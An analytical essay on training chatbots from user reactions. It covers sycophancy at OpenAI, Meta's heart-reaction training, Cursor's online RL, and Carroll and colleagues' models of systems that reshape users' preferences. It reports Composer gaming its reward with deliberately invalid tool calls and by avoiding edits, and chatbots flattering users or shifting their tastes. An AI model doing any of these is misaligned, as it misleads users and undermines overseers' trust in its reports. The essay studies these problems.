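OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

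A modest change in the weights of the reward signals could make training favor flattery, even if users' reactions stayed the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a candid one on the main signal and 1.5 points above it on thumbs ratings. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.25 lower overall, and if it has 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.25 higher. With a KL weight of 0.1, training would divide the odds of the flattering answer over the candid one by about 12 in the first case and multiply them by about 12 in the second.

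OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, and they liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that these users were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and followed the users' preference.

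OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The complaints came within two days, which is very soon for people to tire of a style they had enjoyed, so the problem may not have been a stale reward, although OpenAI's description sounds like one. "Short-term" could also mean that a thumbs-up records whether an answer pleased someone, not whether they deserved the praise. A person can enjoy a compliment and later regret acting on it without any change in taste.

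The people who complained were probably also different from those who had liked the update in testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users. If nine in ten users slightly preferred the new version and the tenth hated it, the test would favor the new version, but many people would still complain online.

Some users may really have changed their minds, because they learned more about the chatbot rather than because they got bored with it. After the release, people could compare the replies they received. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Anyone who saw that exchange had a reason to discount the chatbot's praise for their own plans. OpenAI could have checked for such a change by tracking the test group's ratings from day to day, as web companies do to find novelty effects,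 but neither company statement gives daily ratings or the length of the test.

The late March version that OpenAI restored was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. Each of these two releases flattered users more than the one before, which resembles the escalation example, in which users always want slightly warmer praise than they are used to. But OpenAI says it added the thumbs reward in April, so something else probably made the March version flattering.

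GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than the model before it. Some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT, and customers were soon able to choose its personality. Also in October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

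People who have adapted to warmth would dislike a cooler release at first, and so would people who had always wanted a warm chatbot. To tell these groups apart, OpenAI would have needed to check whether the same users' complaints faded over the autumn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figures on that. Either way, OpenAI's managers decided how to respond to users, which managers can do even if the reward model stays frozen.

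After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but didn't say how it would measure that. Daily return visits would be an obvious measure, but the flattering update had done well on them.

### Love reactions at Meta

Meta published a more detailed account of training on users' reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on an answer and leave a heart, called a Love reaction, though only about one answer in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts. The model predicts whether the user will leave a heart, based on the answer and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

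They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
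| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The 28% gain has a 95% interval of about 19% to 37%, well above zero. The 9.7% gain is much less certain, with an interval of about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, since Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent although many came from the same people. They also report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero.

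The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye too often, including in conversations that people didn't want to end. When one user typed gibberish several times, it kept wishing them a fantastic day and signing off. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The extra farewells are a case of overoptimisation and would have happened even with an audience that never changed. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

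However, farewells account for little of the gain. Even if the extra farewells had received hearts at twice the average rate, they would have added only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The rest probably came from tone, since the chatbot's most visible change was becoming more positive and bubbly. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings of the warmer chatbots fell with use, and ratings of emotional conversations fell relative to those of political ones.

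It is unknown whether Meta's users also tired of the cheerful tone. Han and colleagues give the number of prompts in the test but not how long it ran. They report a single rate of hearts for each version, without breaking it down by day or by how long each user had been using the new version. The 28% could be a lasting gain or a strong first reaction that faded within weeks.

The reported link between hearts and return visits is only a correlation. New users whose share of answers with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. People who like a chatbot both leave hearts and return, so training for more hearts might not bring anyone back. Even if hearts caused people to return, increasing the share of answers with hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

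One of their tests does bear on staleness, because it used 5,000 conversations that took place after the last one in the reward model's training data. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But this measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it could still have been 85% if every user had become half as likely to leave a heart.

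The reward model also predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from users. For the two versions trained on hearts, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the hearts themselves. This is consistent with overoptimisation, but the differences are within the margin of error. Han and colleagues recommend using such scores, together with checks on safety and helpfulness, to decide which versions to release. If users stopped liking cheerfulness and Meta never updated the reward model, relying on its scores would hold back the plainer versions that users had come to prefer.

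### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI later traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did without that personality.

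OpenAI had trained the personality with its own reward signal, and nothing in the company's account suggests that this signal came from users' reactions. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also increased without them, by nearly the same proportion.

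Later training could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as examples for other models to imitate, and a search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. This is a kind of lock-in that doesn't require users to choose anything, and it also delayed the fix. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

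The fault lay in the repetition, which a reward that scores one answer at a time can't detect, because it gives the thousandth goblin the same bonus as the first. One remedy is to make the bonus depend on how common the word already is:

bonus = 0.1 − 5 × (share of recent answers containing the word)

With these invented numbers, mentioning goblins would raise the policy's reward until they appeared in 2% of its answers, and further mentions would lower it. But developers would have to know which words to count. OpenAI's investigators also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

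OpenAI's employees found the goblins in the chatbot's answers funny at first and worrying later. The goblins also appeared more often over those months, so the change in the employees' reaction doesn't show that any one goblin had become less funny. OpenAI could have tested this by comparing how regular users and newcomers reacted to the same saved answer with one goblin.

### Bad prose or tired readers

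In August 2026, The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, reported that the writing style of Anthropic's Opus 5 was the top complaint in two Reddit forums about Claude. Developers said they couldn't read what it wrote, and Anthropic added a "Concise" style the same day. Complaints like these could mean that the prose is bad, or that it is fine but people have read too much of it.

*I Think I Have LLM Burnout* (Scollon, 2026) describes overexposure first-hand. Scollon, a software developer, had been reading AI text for hours a day for about a year and had come to dread it a little in the last few months. The problem was seeing the same habits day after day, from several companies' models, rather than any single habit. Thane Ruthenis had a similar experience in early 2025 with Deep Research, a tool that writes long summaries. Some of the summaries were a pleasure to read at first,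 but then the effect disappeared.

Neither account is unambiguous evidence of boredom. Scollon also complains of false assumptions and invented facts. Ruthenis decided that the summaries had been mostly "slop" all along, which is closer to noticing existing flaws than to growing tired of something good.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Anthropic engineer Jackson Kernion acknowledged that Claude's prose had got worse. He said that training after Opus 4.6 had concentrated on mathematics and code, and that Claude had also had a lot of practice writing technical explanations for other AI models. Those models have a far larger working memory than people, so Claude learned a dense style that suits them but overloads human readers. Kernion thinks Opus 5.5 strikes a better balance, though it has not overtaken Opus 4.6. On this account, the reward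 came from the wrong audience rather than an outdated one, so newer judgments from AI readers would not have helped.

The timing supports Kernion, at least for Claude. General weariness with AI prose should build gradually and affect every model, as the rising standards of Chatbot Arena's voters did. It would not easily explain why complaints focused on Opus 5 or why the engineer in charge was happier with the next release. But Kernion gave no reader ratings. Wu and colleagues point out that public complaints often omit the exact model and that published studies usually test older ones, so it is difficult to match complaints to releases.

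Evidence also suggests that some AI prose is hard to read even for people new to it. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that leading models overuse several constructions that earlier research has shown to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and relative clauses without "that", as in "the report the committee rejected". The excess was smaller in essays and varied between models.

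Prose can also lack variety without being hard to read. In *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), people's writing varied more than models' did, both within one person's texts on a subject and between people. This makes overexposure more likely, because fifty answers from one model vary less than fifty texts by one person. The finding doesn't establish that AI prose has become less varied over time.

The habits themselves keep changing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 by nine models on the same topics, looking for "tells", words and patterns that AI overuses. Eleven well-known tells had weakened by an average of 21% to 50%, depending on the family of models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used well-known tells less often than people did. But it had about 3,700 tells in total, slightly more than its predecessor, and the two models shared only 45% of their combined tells.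 One that Astra uses especially often is "rather than". *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports the same research group's figures for Claude. The overall word use of Opus 5.5 was 19% closer to human writing than that of Opus 5, but 2,548 tells remained.

The counts are consistent with readers learning to spot a habit, developers removing it, and another taking its place, but they don't include readers' reactions or developers' reasons. Some of the decline is also due to selection. A tell becomes famous because some model overused it, so most later models will use it less even if nobody tries to suppress it.

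Researchers could separate the explanations by randomly assigning people either to read one chatbot's answers every day for a month or to avoid AI prose as far as they could. Both groups would then rate unlabelled answers on matched topics from an old version and a new one, both one at a time and in sets of twenty.

| Main cause | Readers who avoided AI prose | Daily readers | Daily readers after a month's break |
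|---|---|---|---|
| The prose got worse | Prefer the old answers | Prefer the old answers by a similar margin | No change |
| Readers have had too much of it | Like old and new answers equally | Like both less than the other group does | Ratings recover |
| The prose became narrower | Like single answers, but mark down sets of new ones | Mark down sets of new answers even more | Single answers recover, but sets still bore them |

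Ratings could fall for more than one reason. If the first group rated old answers at 70 and new ones at 62, and the daily readers rated them at 58 and 50, then worse prose lowered ratings by 8 points and a month of reading lowered them by another 12. Researchers could also insert some well-known tells of machine writing into articles by people. If daily readers rated those articles lower too, and a break made no difference, then readers would have come to associate the phrases with machines, and better writing around them might not help.

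### Products that retrain within hours

Most companies release a new model every few months. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, updates some of its models several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

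0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance. The programmer's choice is itself the reward, with no separate reward model to go out of date.

Releasing a version and collecting the reactions for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accept almost the same number as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main gain is fewer unwanted interruptions.

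The method collects no reactions to suggestions that nobody sees. If programmers came to like a kind of suggestion they used to reject, the model could learn this only if it still happened to show some.

Cursor can update Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports A/B test results for Composer 1.5 without giving margins of error or the length of the tests. The model's edits stayed in programmers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

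The Composer team also reports two ways the model exploited its reward. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and the team originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. The team now counts invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

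Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, so each exploit reveals a flaw that developers can fix. But someone has to notice the exploit first. Users' reactions alone didn't stop Composer from avoiding edits, and the team caught the problem by monitoring a separate metric.

Rapid retraining handles changes in the policy well, because the training data always comes from the current version or one very close to it. It is less useful for slow changes in the audience. Composer learns from reactions that usually arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. These include some evidence of the code's quality, such as whether the programmer kept the edit, but an hour is too short to show whether someone will tire of a chatbot's joke.

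GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company first trained Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters are still in the code later, and a newer model raised that number by 20%.

Users' reactions can also reach a model by a slower route. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, describes how Cursor uses thumbs ratings, written comments and A/B tests to decide what to test and train in the next version. Software can grade many of the resulting tasks, and those grades stay valid when users' tastes change. But the choice of tasks still reflects complaints about an earlier model. Robinson suggests replacing an evaluation once models' scores cluster around 90%, but gives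 no equivalent rule for when to stop using an old complaint.

If a company retrained a chatbot's style this quickly, even tiny steps could overshoot. In the two-style example, let p be the share of playful answers that the chatbot now writes and s the share that users are used to. Suppose a lead of 0.1 in appeal moves the chatbot's share by 10 points a month, spread over checkpoints five hours apart, and users close 63% of the gap between s and p in a month. With time in months,

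dp/dt = 3 − 5s
ds/dt = p − s

Users who have tired of an all-playful chatbot prefer plain answers, and keep preferring them for weeks after the chatbot starts to change. The share of playful answers drops from 100% to almost nothing in about 25 days, climbs back to around 90% by the tenth week, falls to about 45% six weeks later, and eventually settles at 60%. The overshoot disappears only if retraining is at least twenty times slower. Testing each checkpoint against the previous one would give little warning, because no single checkpoint changes the playful share by more than 1.4 percentage points.

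## Whether the first, the latest or the settled reaction should count

Developers who refresh a reward model assume that newer reactions are a better target than older ones. That is reasonable if tastes have drifted for outside reasons, but harder to defend if the chatbot changed the people who now judge it. Suppose a novelist asks for blunt criticism in January but, after months of compliments from the chatbot, prefers compliments by June. The same person has now expressed two conflicting preferences, and fresh data contains only the later one.

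*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for deciding whose evaluation a system should serve when the system can change that evaluation. All eight have serious flaws, and several correspond to what developers already do with reward models.

### A person whose judgment can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). The world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. A Dynamic Reward MDP adds θ, the person's state of mind, which covers everything that affects their judgments, including beliefs and moods. Each action can change the person as well as the world, with probabilities

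T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The same event can therefore have one score from the person as they are now and another from the person they will be next year. Treating θ as one more fact about the world doesn't remove the conflict, because the developer still has to choose whose score to use at each step.

In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Showing him one makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The original Bob scores seeing a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10, while the believer scores them at 100 and −100. Each version of Bob also applies his scores to times when he holds the other view, so the original Bob wants to be shown no conspiracy theories even if he later becomes a believer.

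The table gives the totals over three steps, starting with the original Bob.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Always show theories | Never show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, ignoring later steps | −100 (first step) | 10 (first step) |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | 300 | 30 |
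| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | 30 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not change him | Not allowed | 30 |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the developer considers right | −300 or 300 | 30 or −300 |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob | Not allowed | Allowed |

### How the objectives fail

Using Bob's initial scores protects him if he starts with his original views. But if he is already a believer when the developers first ask him, the same rule makes the system keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his old views, the system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Here Bob's views get stuck, rather than the mix of outputs. Retraining may not change them, because if the developers ask him again while he is a believer, he will say he wants to remain one.

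Acting on people's initial evaluation can also lead them to abandon it. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become one, and once he does, he scores every step at −10.

Real-time reward adds up the scores Bob gives each step as he experiences it. Converting him lowers the total by 100 at first, but his approval as a believer soon makes up for the loss. Even if the initial loss were 10,000, the gains would outweigh it after 113 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for permanent changes. If the person's average score can be higher after the change than without it, the change raises the total over a long enough horizon, however large the initial loss.

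This objective can override a preference that never changes. Suppose a person has two possible states and in both prefers by 5 points that the system do nothing, but in one state scores everything 20 points higher. The system gets the highest score by acting to keep the person in the more generous state. Pairwise comparisons would reveal only the 5-point preference. A chatbot trained for thumbs-up ratings over many months could similarly get better ratings by making its users easier to please.

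Myopic reward counts only the current step, so the system doesn't try to change the original Bob, but it still reinforces his beliefs once he is a believer. It can also favor clickbait, which pleases readers at first and then makes them distrust later recommendations. A longer horizon would take that distrust into account, but might also reward slower kinds of influence.

Final reward is the most permissive option. Once converted, Bob approves of everything that led to his conversion, so the system would convert him even if it could take only one step.

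Under the natural shifts, constrained and ParetoUD objectives, the system leaves the original Bob alone. A second example from Carroll and colleagues, with exactly the same numbers, shows the weakness of these objectives. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana hates being nudged, but once she has exercised she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Under all three objectives, the trainer may not nudge her. Anyone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana can't get both from one general rule, because the two problems are mathematically identical. Privileged reward works only if the developer already knows which version of each person to trust.

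The constrained objective would rule out almost every chatbot, because it bans changing people's reactions and people get used to any style they read often. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows influence, but only if every version of the person finds the system at least as good as having no system. It can permit helping someone who is stuck between two careers and would be happier in either. But Kanwal and Tran point out that doing nothing always passes this test and, in realistic cases, might often be the only option that does.

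### What developers are choosing when they retrain

A frozen reward model scores answers by initial reactions, though usually those of hired raters rather than the chatbot's users. Within a single answer, it is closer to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading all of it. An answer can therefore earn a high score by flattering them or hiding information as they read. The training is also myopic, because it usually rewards each answer without considering the rest of the conversation. Carroll and colleagues accept that all these comparisons are approximate, since they depend on what counts as a step.

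Repeatedly retraining the reward model moves the chatbot's target towards people's current evaluations. Each reward model is still frozen between releases, so the chatbot serves people as they were when evaluations were last collected. Collecting evaluations more often shortens this delay, but it gives Bob's evaluations after his conversion at least as much weight as those from before it.

Developers could approximate natural shifts reward by recruiting raters who don't use the chatbot and collecting their reactions every year. Fashion and the news would still affect these raters, so their judgments would show how tastes were changing without the product, but not what regular users had learned from using it.

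Training for long-run approval gives the system an incentive to shape its audience, and developers can create this incentive unintentionally. Suppose a chatbot chooses each answer to maximise the predicted chance that the user is still active a month later. It chooses one answer at a time, but the prediction includes the effects of everything it will do during that month. After each release, the developers retrain the predictor on what happened, and the chatbot chooses answers using the new predictions. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop is a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. It finds that policy only if the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, which is unlikely in a real product. They cite YouTube's 2016 ranking of videos by expected session watch time as a practical example of a system that optimises a long-term measure one step at a time.

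### Boredom without a change of mind

Someone who turns down a second breakfast because they are full still likes breakfast as much as before. Carroll and colleagues think that being full should generally not count as a change in a person's reward function, although current methods of learning rewards may not be able to distinguish the two.

In the two-style example, if a style's share of recent answers, s, is part of the state of the world, then the appeal of playful answers, 8 − 4s, is a single reward function that never changes. A newcomer's reaction gives its value at s = 0, and a regular user's gives its value at s = 1. Their reactions differ only because their recent answers differ. The developers need the whole formula, which leads to the mixture with 40% playful answers, and don't have to decide which user is right.

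The novelist's case is different if in January she wanted the blunt criticism to continue even if she later came to prefer praise. Developers could look for such conflicts by asking new users what they would want after reading a hundred answers in one style, then comparing these predictions with the choices of people who have read a hundred. If the predictions match the choices, boredom is the simpler explanation. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because people may be bad at predicting their own boredom.

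### In favour of late reactions

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* that first impressions of a work are unreliable. A "flutter or hurry of thought" during the first reading hides its merits and defects, so he recommended going through it more than once. He also retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong, which proves both men right.

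Regular users of a chatbot may be like those tasters. After a hundred compliments, they may notice that it compliments everybody. The experiments with Millais's and Kinkade's paintings weakly support the idea that repetition exposes flaws.

But experience can also dull judgment. Hume himself says that a man with a fever shouldn't trust his palate, and a reader who is sick of chatbot prose may be in a similar condition. Later approval is no more reliable. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that repeated choices may reflect earlier exposure, an existing preference or both. Some participants in the month-long chatbot trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, so their continued use would have been poor evidence that it was good for them.

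Late reactions deserve extra weight when people can say what they noticed and someone can check it. For example, the complaint "it praised a plan with an obvious hole in it" can be checked against the plan. A user who says only "I'm tired of this" hasn't identified a flaw, though the tiredness is still a reason to give that user something else.

### In favour of early reactions

A joke doesn't get worse because one person has heard it fifty times, and somebody who hasn't heard it can still laugh. If developers remove every style that bores their regular users, newcomers lose styles they would have enjoyed. An early reaction is also less likely to have been shaped by the system being judged.

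Hume's best evidence for late judgments also partly supports this view. He trusts the "durable admiration" that Homer's poems have earned over two thousand years. Most of that admiration came from new readers in each generation, not from one group that read Homer every day. A style can be admired for generations and still tire anyone who reads too much of it.

Early reactions describe little of a regular user's experience. In the two-style example, a newcomer who receives only playful answers prefers them for the first 50. For somebody who reads 1,000 answers a year, that is 5% of the year's answers. Raters new to a style can accurately predict how other newcomers will react, but if developers apply those ratings to everybody, most of the year's answers will go to people whose reactions have since changed.

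### Asking people on reflection

Another option is to ask people what they think after they have had time to consider the relevant facts. Their answer could correct a hasty first reaction or a tired late one. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) examines a test of this kind for government "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. Under the original test, a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, under ideal conditions for thinking about it.

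Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have produced the approval. A person who prefers to stay childless might, after a nudge, adopt a child, come to love the child and be glad of the nudge. He shows that asking people both before and after doesn't solve this problem. Suppose someone values a life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. After adopting, they value the two at 12 and 8. They favour adopting both times, yet their life has become much worse by their own estimate.

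Escalating praise has a milder version of the same problem. People would approve of each increase in warmth both before and after it happens, but their settled approval never rises.

Pettigrew proposes averaging the values a person holds at different times. With weights of ¾ for the present self and ¼ for the future parent, adopting scores 99 and staying childless 120, so the nudge fails. But the method can also justify influence. If the person originally values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, any change that makes the future parent value parenthood above 24 reverses the verdict, as judged before the change. A system that made people very enthusiastic would do well on such a test. Pettigrew also admits that a person may never have decided how much weight to give their future selves.

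Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how dissatisfied people would be when they look back on the whole interaction from their final state of mind. That limit alone would allow Bob's conversion, so they add separate limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs. Somebody then has to decide how much change is too much.

Practical problems remain even if nobody has been manipulated:

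- **General priorities say little about particular texts.** *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people said mattered to them with how they rated chatbot answers in PRISM, a public dataset. Their priorities matched the qualities they perceived in the answers, but on average had almost no relation to measurable features of the text. Requests about length were more informative.
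- **People may not notice that they have changed.** In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, the AI altered participants' behaviour, but the researchers detected no change in how people rated it.
- **The question affects the answer.** Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people preferred a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate.

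Giving people better information helps when they are mistaken, but not always when their values change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that serving "informed preferences", meaning what people would want if they knew more, leaves open what to do when those preferences change. Asking people to reflect is most useful when the question is specific and the effect is known. For example, developers could tell the novelist that the chatbot has praised 95% of her drafts, show her some examples and ask whether she wants that to continue.

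### When no reaction is mistaken

Later knowledge can show that a thumbs-up for code was wrong when it was given, but it can't show that about a thumbs-up for a joke. Hume describes the view that "All sentiment is right", because a feeling doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. On that view, a laugh in January and a groan in June are both correct, and a considered opinion in July is a third reaction, no more correct than the other two.

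Hume doesn't fully accept this. He thinks anyone who ranked the minor poet Ogilby with Milton would be talking nonsense. But his evidence for ranking one poet above another is the agreement of experienced judges over long periods, and a developer with a six-week labelling contract can't wait that long.

If none of the reactions is mistaken, developers can stop looking for the right one and ask how much enjoyment people get over the whole time they use the system. That favours real-time reward, which accounts for boredom because it counts every dull answer as it arrives. But it doesn't penalise a chatbot for making people easier to amuse. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) suggests one reason people might object: they have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone might not mind becoming fonder of puns but strongly object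 to losing patience with long books. Developers could ask about this before the change occurs.

Flattery should be treated differently from jokes here, even though people enjoy both, because it makes claims that can be false. If someone tells a novelist "This is your best chapter yet," an editor can dispute it, and the novelist can be mistaken in believing it however much she likes hearing it.

### An audience of newcomers and regular users

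A chatbot's audience includes people at every stage of getting used to it. Suppose 60% of users are newcomers and 40% are regular users, and that 73% of newcomers but only 27% of regular users choose a playful answer over a plain one. If each user contributes one comparison, playful answers win about 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.19. With a KL weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a playful answer by about 6, for regular users as well as newcomers.

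Now suppose the developers sample comparisons in proportion to use, and regular users read ten times as many answers as newcomers. Newcomers then supply only 13% of the data, playful answers win 33% of the time, and training favours plain ones. The chatbot's style reverses because the developers counted answers instead of people, even though everyone's taste is the same in both datasets.

The choice of alternatives matters too. Carroll and colleagues cite a finding that, under certain assumptions, RLHF combines conflicting raters' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. Suppose the 60% always prefer playful to plain and plain to terse, while the 40% prefer plain to terse and terse to playful. Playful beats plain in a direct comparison, but if the data covers all three pairs equally, plain wins 70% of its comparisons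 and playful only 60%, so the reward model ranks plain first.

Much of this conflict disappears if the reward model takes the user's recent history as an input. The chatbot can then be playful with newcomers and plainer with people who have had enough. In the two-style example, a chatbot that always gave each user the style that currently appealed to them more would settle at 60% playful answers, the same mixture that gradual retraining reaches. To train such a reward model, developers need reactions from people with many different histories, including some who have stopped using the product. They also need to be careful about combining it with training for long-run approval, because a record of how each user's taste responds to exposure is what a system would need to change that taste.
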